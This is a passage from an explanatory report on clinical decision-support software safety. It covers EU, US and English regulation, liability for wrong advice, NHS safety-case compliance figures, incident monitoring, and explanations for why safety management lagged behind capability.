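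The AI Act adds duties for hospitals as well as suppliers. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, hospitals must choose qualified people to supervise each high-risk system and give them the power to switch it off. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that the Medical Device Regulation has no specific requirement of this kind. Such supervision could help when a system starts to fail, but only if the supervisors can still recognise a wrong answer without relying on the system.

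Manufacturers object to following both the EU's AI Act and its medical device rules. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the AI requirements applied only through the device rules, but lawmakers refused. As a compromise, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties it can limit because the device rules already give equal protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework, so the requirements for 2028 could still change.

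The three regimes ask suppliers for quite different evidence:

| Regime | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| United States, exempt software | No evidence to the FDA | No device duties |
| United States, device | Evidence to the FDA where clearance or approval applies | Reports of deaths and serious injuries, and tests of changes |
| England | Safety case for the organisations that buy the product | Updates to the hazard log and safety case |
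| European Union | Evidence to a notified body for most decision support | Monitoring under the device rules, with AI Act duties from August 2028 |

### Who is responsible when the advice is wrong?

Regulation is meant to prevent injuries, and liability law determines who pays for them. Courts generally compare a doctor's conduct with that of a reasonable and careful professional. Mitchell and Ploem say that under existing legal norms the treating doctor keeps final responsibility, so "the computer recommended it" is unlikely to be a complete defence. A hospital may also be liable for its staff's mistakes and for its own choices, such as switching off a safety check.

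A supplier can be liable even if it was careful. Fox and Thomson thought a supplier's best defence against a negligence claim would be documents showing good practice. Such documents help less under strict product liability, which Mitchell and Ploem describe in UK law, because an injured patient has to show that a defective product caused the harm but does not have to prove that the supplier was careless.

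The woman whose kidney function the software overestimated could argue that the software was defective even though it met its specification. She could say that users would expect a dosing program to allow for patients with very little muscle or warn about them. Her doctor might also be at fault if a reasonable doctor would have noticed the muscle loss and questioned the result.

Product liability claims over software have depended on whether the law treats it as a product or a service, which many countries have debated. An EU directive adopted in 2024 expressly counts software as a product and is due to apply to products sold from December 2026.

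Mitchell and Ploem doubt that a supplier could escape liability by blaming the doctor, because the supplier can foresee that doctors will rely on its software. A doctor who misuses the software or misreads its output may be responsible instead. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* finds that in Australia the doctor's independent role helps shield developers from regulators' attention. A supplier could therefore face little regulatory scrutiny before an injury occurs and still be liable for it.

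Even strict liability helps little when nobody can prove what caused the harm, as with the man whose QRISK2 score was too low. The faulty calculator could have caused many heart attacks among thousands of such patients without any one patient being able to prove that it caused his. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for finding the fault early.

The law also limits safety testing. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to possible kidney injury. Mitchell and Ploem report that the UK's Information Commissioner found the transfer unlawful and was not persuaded that testing the app's safety required so many records.

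### Would stricter rules delay useful tools?

Critics of the 2022 FDA guidance, including the current chairman of the US Senate's health committee, accused the FDA of adding conditions Congress had not written and of holding back innovation, Covington reports. According to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, one petitioner, Evans, argued that the guidance restricted the information doctors could use and pass on to patients. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that when the FDA loosened the guidance in 2026, its commissioner, Martin Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the FDA did not ask for public comments first, which was unusual for changes of this size.

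Delaying a system can also do harm. Suppose again that a prescribing system prevents fifty serious mistakes a year in one hospital and causes five. If a safety review delays it by a year, the hospital suffers 45 more mistakes that year than it would have with the system. If the review then removes all five of the mistakes the system causes each year, it will take nine years to make up for the delay.

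The result changes if the system is less useful. If it prevents only eight mistakes a year and causes five, a year's delay leads to a net three more mistakes, which the review makes up for within eight months. Before release, nobody can be sure which kind of system they have. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, looked accurate in the company's own documents but did much worse in Michigan.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, defended oversight by arguing that inaccurate advice can do serious harm. RAPS (2017) quotes his example of software that analyses a spinal fluid test to tell tuberculous meningitis from viral meningitis. An error could leave a patient without treatment for a deadly infection, while an unnecessary vaccination reminder does little harm. This is a good argument for strict rules on some products, and the FDA partly follows it by holding that software for urgent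 decisions fails the fourth criterion. But the Act's criteria depend heavily on the type of data and on whether a doctor can review the advice, which are imperfect guides to how much harm an error could do.

Safety rules also need not cause long delays. A small supplier could write a safety case while it builds a product, as the English standards expect, and a hospital could start with one ward and watch for problems. This would delay a good system much less than a full trial would, though the work would still be a burden for a supplier with few staff.

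A review before release cannot establish how a system will perform in every hospital. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* argues that regulators should ideally assess the software together with the people and workplace around it, but accepts that regulators lack the expertise and resources to do this fully. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, but it can require a supplier to provide training, as it did for IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. It could also require tests of how doctors and nurses respond to a product's advice, and regular reviews of treatment rates after release, which might reveal that a tool was gradually changing how doctors treat patients.

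## How much safety management do suppliers and hospitals carry out?

England's standards require suppliers and hospitals to write safety documents, which researchers can count. Safety management is also likely to be more advanced in England than elsewhere. *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2012 review of national programmes for health software safety that judged England's the oldest and most developed, with the United States and Canada at an earlier stage.

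No national body checks whether NHS organisations comply. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues therefore sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 of them in early 2025 for their study, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025). Most were hospital trusts, and 42 were integrated care boards, which plan local services. The researchers asked each organisation how many health IT systems it used, and how many of those had a safety case report from the supplier, the organisation itself, or both.

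Of the 239 organisations, 204 (85%) replied, and 178 gave a total number of systems. These totals added up to 14,747 installations. A product used by ten trusts counts ten times because each trust has to assess it in its own setting.

### How many systems have the documents?

| Safety case reports held | Share of installations |
|---|---|
| From both the supplier and the organisation | 17.3% |
| From the supplier only | 8.7% |
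| From the organisation only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The figures add up to a little over 100% because each covers a slightly different group of organisations, with between 8,500 and 9,300 installations. The number of systems counted as having no safety documents was 5,982. The widely reported figure of more than 10,000 is an extrapolation to the organisations that gave incomplete answers. If those organisations also keep worse records, the true total is higher than the extrapolation.

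Organisations with many systems tended to do worse. In the typical organisation, 25.6% of systems had both reports, compared with 17.3% of all installations. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every system they used, but eight were integrated care boards, which typically have about three systems. The other five were hospital trusts, the largest of which had 50 systems, so full documentation is possible for a medium-sized trust, though rare.

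Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, found the results "alarming" but not surprising.

### Missing paperwork or missing work?

Someone may have looked for hazards even where a document is missing. The request also covered clerical software, so a purchasing system without a safety case counted as much as a dosing program without one.

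Clerical software could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. If half of the installations were clerical and every fully documented system was clinical, the share of clinical systems with both reports would be 17.3 ÷ 50, or about 35%. For that share to reach even 50%, about two thirds of all installations would have to be clerical.

Some organisations made the opposite mistake and counted too few systems. Three hospital trusts reported only three systems each, while another reported 1,115. One organisation thought the standards applied only to its five core patient record systems. Any other systems it used, whether or not they had documents, are missing from the figures.

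It is hard to tell from individual replies whether a trust lost the paperwork or never did the safety work. CLCH's *FOI/25/360* (2025), the reply of a community health trust in London, lists 48 systems, 32 of them with both reports. DBTH (2025), the hospital trust for Doncaster and Bassetlaw, reported 30 systems but said it held no validated data on how many had both. Its staff may have analysed the hazards of all, some or none of these systems.

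One organisation did not request the supplier's safety case when it bought software, because it expected suppliers to provide it anyway, and it kept no record of whether they had. The supplier may well have done the safety analysis. Another organisation had started its safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A third reviewed its older systems after a serious incident or when they were due for further development. Both of these organisations had left older systems in use without a safety analysis.

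Lost paperwork is also a safety problem, because if a hospital can't find the hazard log for its prescribing software, the staff who install the next update won't know which safeguards to test again. Oskrochi and colleagues go further and treat undocumented systems as unassessed. A particular undocumented system may have been assessed, but a hospital that can't produce the analysis has little reason to rely on it.

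The safety officers' council has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble are likely to carry less risk. Long use tends to expose faults that staff can see, such as a screen that freezes. It is much less likely to expose hidden faults like the one in SystmOne's QRISK2 calculator, which lasted seven years before anyone dealt with it.

### What the safety cases contain

Habli, White and colleagues studied the quality of safety management. In 2016 they held three workshops with 34 people who developed, used or assessed health software. Safety experts at NHS Digital, the body that then ran the standards, also reviewed safety case reports for 20 systems, including electronic prescribing and maternity records.

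They found two strengths. Hazard logs and safety cases had come into wide use, which gave engineers and clinicians a common way to discuss risk. Clinicians also led most of the analysis, and organisations had come to see a clinical safety officer's advice as necessary before approving a system.

The hazards were often badly described. Some entries were technical failures, such as "network unavailability", with no explanation of how they might harm a patient. Others were vague, such as "wrong prescription". One participant said the NHS was used to thinking about risks but did not know what a hazard was.

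*Development and piloting of a software tool* (Habli, Jia and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a more useful entry: an obstetrician on a maternity ward prescribes the wrong dose of insulin for a pregnant woman with diabetes. A team that reads this can decide to add a second check for insulin on that ward, but it can do very little with an entry that says only "wrong prescription".

Estimates of risk were also weak. The teams rarely had data on how often a fault occurred, so they relied on expert judgement, often without explaining it. Some confused the likelihood of a hazard with the likelihood of harm. In the example of the child weighed in pounds, pharmacists catch four of the five errors each year, so a team that counted all five as overdoses would overstate the risk fivefold.

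Even a careful team can struggle to rate a hazard on the usual risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood. When a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic, the most likely result is no reaction or a mild rash, but a few patients could die. The matrix allows only one severity and one likelihood for each hazard, so the team could rate this one as "rash, likely" or "death, very unlikely", and the two ratings may give different levels of risk.

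The most common safeguard was training, which the workshop participants considered weak. They preferred to redesign the software so that the hazard could not arise. But teams often did the analysis too late for redesign to be practical, and some treated the analysis as a formality. Hospitals that provided staff and money typically used them to confirm that the risk was acceptable rather than to find out whether it was.

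There was also little evidence that the safeguards worked. A safety case might list an alert as protection against overdoses with no evidence that doctors noticed it.

The average hospital probably does worse than these findings suggest. NHS Digital invited the participants for their expertise, and the 20 reports came from organisations that had submitted them for review. Only one person reviewed each report, so a stricter or more lenient reviewer might have judged it differently. The work is about ten years old, and Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess quality, so nobody knows whether the documents have improved since.

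### When hospital teams wrote their own

Between 2011 and 2016, teams at nine British hospital sites took part in a programme in which they tried to write safety cases for parts of their care, such as prescribing in an emergency admissions unit or handing over children with complex illnesses. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the programme using 143 interviews and the 13 safety cases it produced. The safety cases covered whole processes of care, in which software was only one part.

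The teams were good at finding hazards. A team typically identified about 22, and one team found 99 ways its process could fail. Staff who had worked in a hospital for years learned new things about their colleagues' work. The teams could fix some of the problems themselves, such as unclear responsibility for a task.

The teams found it much harder to show that care was safe. None of the 13 safety cases made a clear safety claim and supported it with a strong argument, and none explicitly discussed whether risks were as low as reasonably practicable. Many listed what the team had done instead of explaining how safe the result was. The teams lacked the expertise of professional safety engineers, and some of the worst hazards came from staff shortages or incompatible computer systems, which the teams could not fix.

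An honest safety case may have to conclude that a system is unsafe, as one team told its hospital's board about its own processes. Such a safety case is more useful to patients than a reassuring one that overlooks the problem, but a survey like Oskrochi's would count both as complete.

Finding a hazard also did not guarantee that the hospital would deal with it. Senior managers had to choose between hazards the teams had predicted and those that had already injured someone. One compared this to waiting for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing. Others worried that hundreds of safety cases would go unread, or that the hospital would spend money on a hazard just because someone had written about it. These concerns are reasonable, but a hospital that always gives priority to past injuries will keep missing the chance to prevent a hazard's first injury.

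Habli, Jia and colleagues tried something narrower, a safety case for electronic prescribing at three hospitals. Their team of 13 included doctors, nurses, pharmacists, safety engineers and supplier staff. The team first had to redraw the hospitals' prescribing diagrams because they showed mouse clicks instead of clinical decisions. Over eight workshops, it then went through the software's 18 functions, looking for drugs that were left out, duplicated or wrongly chosen.

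The analysis produced no significant new safeguards, but the team did learn which existing ones mattered. One was a design that made it hard for doctors to type a prescription in their own words, so that they would choose from a list. The team realised that the hospitals needed to keep checking how often doctors got round this. The lesson is useful, but it comes from researchers who were testing their own method, and the study did not measure whether patients were safer afterwards.

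Different teams may also reach different results. In *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services*, Despotou, Ryan and colleagues (2017) note this problem with failure modes and effects analysis, the most used method of this kind in healthcare. In this method, a team lists how each step could fail and what would follow. Despotou and colleagues' framework assigns each safeguard to somebody, such as the software supplier, who must then provide evidence that it works. They tried the framework on one emergency department service and judged it from their own experience.

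### Who has time to do the work?

In August 2026, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* announced the results of a follow-up to the freedom-of-information study. The follow-up found that hospital trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, and integrated care boards had 0.4. Even these numbers may be too high, because many officers do the work alongside another job. In 11 organisations, clinical safety was part of the role of a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, and 22 organisations could not say how much time anyone spent on it.

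About 71% of installations at trusts had neither report, which would be about 76 of the 107 systems that the average trust reported. As a rough estimate, suppose that each needs 48 hours of a safety officer's time, half for eight three-hour workshops and half for writing, and that a full-time officer works 1,600 hours a year. The 76 systems would then take 3,648 hours, and 1.3 officers would need about 21 months to clear the backlog if they did nothing else.

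In practice, officers would also have to deal with new systems, updates and incidents. But the calculation suggests that the backlog is manageable, especially if they start with the dangerous systems and hold fewer than eight workshops for low-risk ones, such as programs that book meeting rooms.

Giving safety officers enough expertise may be harder than giving them enough time. Oskrochi and colleagues say that officers typically receive 9 to 12 hours of training before they qualify, much of it online. An officer may then have to tell a hospital's senior managers to delay a system they have already paid for.

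### Checks in each hospital

About 22% of the installations had a safety case from the organisation using them. The 2018 study found that hospitals often used the supplier's hazard log without adapting it enough. A copied log might list wrong weights as a general hazard but leave out the emergency department's old scale that displays pounds.

A local safety case also does not show that the hospital tested the software's accuracy on its own patients, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. Researchers could not repeat the English count in the United States, where the device rules require no such documents for exempt software. Published tests cover only some of the hospitals that use the software. The two 2026 studies of Epic's updated model covered five health systems, but 95 health organisations were using it in August 2025. Others may have tested it without publishing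 the results. Hospitals that publish such studies usually have research staff, so their testing is a poor guide to what small hospitals do.

The English figures combine decision support with other software, and language models with older programs, so they cannot show how many suppliers of language models do work like Penda Health's audit of 100 cases in Nairobi. Oskrochi and colleagues warn against adding such complex tools to hospitals that have not documented the hazards of simpler ones. The warning seems fair, because a language model can go wrong in more ways and needs more of a safety officer's time.

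### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

Three examples that Oskrochi and colleagues collected show how long a fault can last:

| System | Fault | Years until someone found or acted on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's breast screening software | Incompatible systems and a failed safety check | 9 | 122,000 women affected |
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | Wrong matching of medical codes | 7 | 260,000 to 270,000 people affected |
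| Cerner patient records, United States | Orders sent to the wrong place | 2 | 149 cases of harm, possibly more |

The researchers chose these examples because they were serious, so the delays are not typical. "Affected" patients were not necessarily injured. In the QRISK2 case, they were patients whom doctors had to review because their scores might have been wrong.

Fairly simple checks might have revealed these faults, but a safety case left in a filing cabinet would not have. SystmOne's supplier could have invented a few hundred patients, entered their illnesses with the codes that doctors use, and compared the calculator's scores with those from the published formula. Cerner's customers could have compared the number of orders sent each day with the number that reached the right department.

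Incident reports are a poor substitute for such checks. Habli, White and colleagues cite a review of 850 health software problems reported to NHS Digital between 2005 and 2011. Reviewers judged 68% of them hazardous and linked 3% to patient harm, including three deaths. That is only about 120 reports a year for the whole of England. ATHENA, the blood pressure program with a comment box on every page of advice, collected 835 comments from 44 clinicians in 15 months. Most of those comments did not describe faults, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But the difference suggests that a national total depends as much on how easy it is to report a problem as on how many problems there are.

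Hospitals can also switch off a system that causes problems, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. No one has counted how often English hospitals do this, or how often a safety officer stops a system from going live. The 2018 findings suggest that safety officers rarely do so, because a late safety analysis has little influence on whether a hospital uses the software. By then the hospital may have trained its staff and set a date for turning off the old system, and delay would also be dangerous.

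## Why did safety management lag behind capability?

John Fox's group was adapting hazard analysis to medical expert systems by the early 1990s, so a lack of methods cannot explain why many hospitals still run software that nobody has documented as safe.

Fox gave his own explanation in *John Fox on AI safety*, an interview with Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Asked what he had tried to achieve that others had not taken up, Fox said he had thought AI was like medicine, where everyone accepts that drug and equipment makers must show their products are safe and effective before selling them. He had expected suppliers and researchers to accept a similar duty of care, and now calls that naive. In his experience, suppliers concentrated on winning and keeping customers, and most AI researchers saw safety as science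 fiction or as irrelevant to the interesting scientific questions. Developers also seemed certain that the worst would not happen, or that somebody else would deal with it if it did.

Fox knows the commercial side because his group's technology has been turned into products. But he is also explaining why people did not adopt his own methods, and it is easier for him to blame their priorities than the methods. Some developers may have considered HAZOP and safety cases and doubted that they would prevent many injuries, and there is still little direct evidence that they do.

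### Six explanations and what they predict

Fox's account contains several explanations, and other writers have added more. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| Systems became safety-critical gradually, and few people noticed | Even developers with nothing to sell paid little attention to hazards |
| Safety work costs money and may expose a weak product | Suppliers did the work when it was cheap or when customers demanded it |
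| People trusted the clinician to catch mistakes | Software that acts directly on patients got stricter controls than software that gives advice |
| Contracts and legal exemptions moved responsibility to users | Suppliers took more care where they could not pass on the responsibility |
| Harm was hard to see | Controls followed conspicuous disasters |
| Public money rewarded installation | The neglect began or got worse when the payments started |

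### Systems that became dangerous by degrees

When medical computing began, the main question was whether computers could help at all. Wears and Leveson argue that systems built for business or as research prototypes then slowly took on work in which a mistake could kill. For example, a hospital might buy a program to bill patients for their drugs, and years later use the same drug list to tell nurses what to give. The billing program becomes safety-critical gradually, so nobody has an obvious reason to start looking for hazards.

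Wears and Leveson also checked whether medical computing had learned from industries that had managed such risks for decades. They searched for citations of three well-known computer safety textbooks and found 211, none of them in a medical informatics or clinical journal. Even a 2% share would have been about four. But the search was informal and would have missed anyone who had learned the methods from Fox's own book, and an editorial had made the argument to the field in 1993. The search therefore shows that the two fields had little contact, but not that nobody in medicine knew about the problem.

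MYCIN's history fits this explanation well. Its developers at Stanford had no customers to win, so commercial pressure cannot explain why safety was not among their listed reasons for keeping the program out of routine use.

Health care also tended to assume that work on quality would make care safer as well, according to the National Academies, and this made hazards easier to overlook. A hospital that assumed this would have tested whether its dosing program did the arithmetic correctly, but might never have checked whether the dose was safe for a patient with very little muscle.

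Gradual change is a weaker excuse for what happened later. By the end of 2005, major journals had published Koppel's study of errors in order entry and the Pittsburgh study of children's deaths. Suppliers and hospitals could dispute those findings, but they could no longer say that nobody had raised the question. Newer developers have had even more warning, yet Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI research and policy proposals still had not incorporated what safety engineers had learned.

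### Was the work too expensive?

Fox told Muehlhauser that proving a drug safe is expensive and can reveal that the new "wonder-drug" does not work as well as its maker claims. He thinks the same is true of AI. A senior doctor at IBM had a similar worry, and warned colleagues that a rigorous study of Watson for Oncology could embarrass the company. That warning was about the quality of the advice, not its safety, and few companies' internal discussions become public, so it is hard to know how common such worries were.

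Wears and Leveson say a formal safety process is not expensive, and may cost much less than ineffective testing, if it starts with the design. They say adding safety to a finished system is extremely expensive and does not work very well. They give no figures, and both advocate these methods, but the distinction is plausible. For example, a programmer designing a new screen can add a blank unit field for a child's weight in a few days. If 200 hospitals already use the screen, the supplier also has to recheck every calculation that uses a weight, update each hospital's version and warn the staff.

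Cost and gradual change therefore combine to delay safety work. The work is cheap at the beginning, when the program is a prototype or a billing system and nobody thinks it needs any, but has become expensive by the time the program can injure someone.

Wears and Leveson say that customers had little bargaining power over safety, and that both they and the suppliers often had a limited understanding of the hazards. If a hospital cannot tell which products were carefully analysed, it will choose on price and features, and the careful supplier will gain nothing from the money it spent on analysis. Suppliers in that position would behave as Fox describes even if they cared about patients.

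### The doctor as the safeguard

Infusion pumps and pacemakers contain software that acts directly on the patient. Habli and colleagues note that this software has tightly defined functions, which make its behaviour predictable. Advisory software has often had much more freedom, and US law exempts some of it from the medical device rules because a clinician can check the advice. We would expect this difference if lawmakers regarded the clinician as the safeguard, but it could also arise because an overdose from a pump is easier to trace than an injury from bad advice.

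Software suppliers also relied on clinicians to catch errors, and Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda criticised them for it in a 2009 article, which Penn Medicine summarises. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, the law presumes that clinicians can recognise and correct the software's mistakes. The article's examples include software that confused kilograms with pounds when calculating doses, and software that wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. A doctor may notice that a dose is much too large for a child, but she has no similar clue that an allergy warning is missing unless she already knows about the allergy.

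One supplier took the idea further in testimony to the Institute of Medicine in 2011, defining user error as any action inconsistent with the software's documentation. By that definition, a mistake caused by a confusing screen is the user's error as long as the manual describes the screen correctly, which gives the supplier no reason to change it.

Accident investigators in other fields have rejected this reasoning. Dobbe describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. In its first statement, the company said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry, and emphasised that drivers must stay engaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that both drivers had made errors, but also that the car's design had allowed the Tesla's driver to rely too much on the automation.

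The assumption has survived into the era of language models. *Regulating the drafting fiction* examines official guidance on AI scribes, which draft notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient. It finds that checks on suppliers cannot replace the reliability that clinicians must ultimately guarantee in each consultation. In its guidance, Ontario tells health organisations to be cautious about suppliers that disclaim use in "high-risk contexts", because health care is usually a high-risk context.

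Automation bias makes the clinician a weaker safeguard than this approach assumes. But lawmakers and suppliers may have sincerely believed in the approach, and they were mostly right about warnings that show the evidence behind them.

### Who pays for a mistake, and who can talk about it

Many contracts put the clinician's responsibility in writing through a hold-harmless clause, which frees the supplier from responsibility for the consequences of defects in its software. CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) reports that the American Medical Informatics Association called such clauses unethical.

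Who has to pay compensation might affect whether a fault gets fixed. Suppose that 50 hospitals use a program with a fault that will injure ten patients, at a cost of $100,000 each in compensation, and that the supplier could fix it for $200,000. If the supplier has to pay the $1 million in compensation, it has a good reason to fix the fault. If the hospitals have to pay, each would lose $20,000 on average, far less than the cost of the repair, and none of them can change the program anyway.

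Real contracts are less one-sided than this. The Health Care Blog points out that a supplier's first draft is only an opening bid, even when it disclaims the accuracy of the software's decision support. A large hospital group can negotiate, but the Institute of Medicine says smaller organisations lack the legal expertise to do so. A contract does not necessarily stop an injured patient from suing the supplier.

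A second kind of clause limits what customers can say about the software. HealthExec reports that Politico reviewed 11 contracts from US hospitals and health systems, and that ten contained terms that could prevent customers from disclosing large amounts of information. Suppliers replied that the terms protect intellectual property and that they rarely invoke them. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) quotes a commentator who had spoken to lawyers with experience of hundreds of such contracts. According to the commentator, the lawyers had never seen a true gag clause and said doctors could criticise their software publicly as long as they respected the confidentiality terms.

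Both accounts can be true, because a doctor may be free to say that an order screen is dangerous but not to publish a picture of it, and another hospital needs the picture to recognise the same problem. According to WBUR (2019), there was no official count of how common the clauses were.

The US government restricted these gag clauses in 2020. If they had been the main obstacle, researchers should then have begun to publish more pictures of unsafe screens. The American Medical Association (2025) cites a 2023 study of articles on the usability and safety of patient records, which found that 7.6% included screenshots before the change and 7.5% after it. This is evidence that gag clauses were not the main obstacle, but it is not decisive, because research takes years to appear, authors may not have known about the change, and hospitals can warn each other by telephone without publishing anything.

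### Harm without a crash

Many controls on drugs and aviation came after highly visible disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and a year later Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing everyone on board, and within about two years Congress created a federal agency to control air traffic and regulate safety. A delay between a technology and its controls is therefore not unique to medicine. Fox makes a similar point about steam engines, which became safer only after boilers had exploded.

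Decision support has had no comparable explosion. It harms patients one at a time, in different hospitals, and most of them were already ill. The Institute of Medicine cites a study in which patients suffered adverse events (injuries from their care) in 33% of hospital admissions, while the hospitals' own reporting systems identified only 1% of those events. At these rates, a hospital with 30,000 admissions a year would have 9,900 with an adverse event and would receive about 99 reports. If software contributed to 99 of those events (one in 100), the hospital would receive about one report of them, and that report might not mention the software.

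The Institute's committee found fewer reported errors than it expected. It concluded that people often failed to recognise harm from software and usually did not report the harm they did recognise. Managers had a reason not to encourage reports. They had spent years and a lot of money on the system, and a complaint could sound like criticism of their decision to buy it.

Aviation also handles near misses better. Pilots and others can report them confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator waives many penalties for unintentional violations that they report. In more than 30 years, the scheme had never breached anyone's confidentiality. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tried a similar scheme for patient safety, alongside its own internal reporting system. Over ten years, the internal system received more than 1,000 reports for each one sent to the NASA-style scheme. Both avoided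 punishing people who reported, but only reports to the internal system led to action plans. Staff may report problems more readily when they expect something to change, though the internal system may also have been more familiar.

Hospitals have often acted when harm or disruption was obvious. The hospital with the corrupted pharmacy database had added its dose-checking routine after a severe accident, and the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts when nurses complained. The amiodarone reminder stopped silently and prompted no similar response.

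A disaster might have brought controls sooner, but drug-style approval would not have solved the whole problem. A tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, but the Leeds program was much less accurate in Copenhagen than in Leeds. An agency that approved it based on its results in Leeds would have missed this.

### Thirty billion dollars for installation

In 2009 the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, which led to an investment of about $30 billion in electronic patient records. Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* describes it as a national campaign to bring these records to every hospital and practice and to speed up the use of decision support.

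Hospitals and doctors had to use certified products to collect the payments. Certification covered clinical functions, security and data exchange. The Institute of Medicine considered these criteria helpful but not enough to ensure safety. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) also reports that some products remained certified and in use even though they failed to meet certain requirements.

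Richard Cook, an anaesthetist on the Institute's committee, told American Medical News that making such large investments and only then looking at safety "borders on recklessness". A hospital that would be paid for installing a system by a certain date, but not for keeping a hazard log, had a financial reason to put off the log.

But HITECH cannot have started the lag, because Fox and Thomson had complained about the neglect of safety in 2002, seven years before the Act. The payments probably made the consequences worse by putting more software into hospitals before anyone had dealt with the problem. Congress could have made a hazard analysis a condition of payment.

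England introduced its safety standards in the same year as HITECH. Doctors made the final decisions there too, and harm from software was no easier to see than in the United States. The Institute of Medicine found that American suppliers and hospitals seldom made an explicit case for the safety of their systems. In England, about 30% of installations had a safety case from the supplier, the organisation using the system, or both. The two findings are not directly comparable, and the countries' health systems differ in many other ways. Still, the English rule seems to have led to safety work that would not otherwise have happened, even without a disaster like an air crash. But most installations had no safety case, so a rule without inspections or enough trained staff was only a partial remedy.

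### Was the lag justified?

Care without computers also kills people. The National Academies cite an estimate of more than 1.5 million preventable drug injuries each year in the United States. If better software would prevent one in ten of them, a one-year national delay would allow 150,000 injuries. Patients hurt by an illegible prescription matter as much as those hurt by a confusing screen, although no supplier is held responsible for their injuries. The Institute of Medicine warned that keeping paper records could put patients at unnecessary risk.

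Strict rules might also have stopped some useful systems from being built. The Institute noted that many people believe regulation has limited innovation in blood banking, but it found no definitive evidence of how regulation would affect health software. Even Koppel, one of the suppliers' strongest critics, said legal changes must not reduce their incentive to innovate.

Medicine may also have needed less safety management than other industries because it kept the most dangerous programs away from patients. Habli and colleagues say that high risks and strict regulation have limited how much decision-making clinicians hand over to digital systems. This defence of the lag fits MYCIN and the AI Clinician, but not order entry or Epic's first sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted.

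The argument from delay is only as strong as the evidence that a system helps patients. For computer-aided prescribing and breast screening, that evidence is fairly good. For many other systems, trials have found almost no measurable change in patients' health, so a few months' delay would have done patients little harm.

The wish to avoid delay might excuse a short analysis before release, but it doesn't justify neglecting to monitor a system afterwards, because monitoring delays nothing. A hospital can install a reminder today and count how often it appears each week. If the count suddenly falls to zero, as it would have done for the amiodarone reminder, someone can investigate.

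Simple reminders need less work in advance. If a program wrongly prompts a nurse to give a flu vaccination, she can check the record in seconds, and an extra dose will rarely do much harm. But simplicity alone is a poor guide to how much work a program needs. QRISK2 is a fixed formula, much simpler than a language model, yet an error in one supplier's version meant doctors had to review more than 260,000 patients. The important questions are how badly an error could hurt someone, how many patients it would reach, and whether anyone would notice.

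In *Dissenting Statement*, Cook went to the other extreme and recommended that the FDA regulate all electronic patient records and their components as Class III devices, its strictest category. This would have put an appointment calendar under the same rules as a program for dosing chemotherapy. Fox and Thomson's proposal to match safety effort to risk answers most of the case for delay without imposing such strict rules on low-risk software.

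The lag was therefore reasonable in the 1970s, when most programs advised on few or no patients, and it remains reasonable for low-risk reminders that somebody monitors. It is much harder to defend for widely used dosing software, risk calculators and sepsis alerts, especially after 2005.

### Which explanations hold up?

Trust in the clinician is the best-documented explanation, appearing in American law and in suppliers' contracts and testimony. The difficulty of seeing harm is almost as well documented, and helps explain why that trust lasted so long. If hospitals do not count the mistakes that doctors fail to catch, the doctors will seem to be catching them all. Gradual change explains the early decades better than commercial motives do, since university researchers neglected hazards too.

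Fox's claim that suppliers put customers ahead of safety is plausible, but it rests mainly on his own experience. The idea that they avoided safety work for fear of exposing weak products is closer to conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to see what suppliers spent on safety and what they said to one another about the results, and companies seldom publish either. The effect of hold-harmless clauses is just as uncertain, because nobody seems to have compared the safety of similar products sold with and without them.
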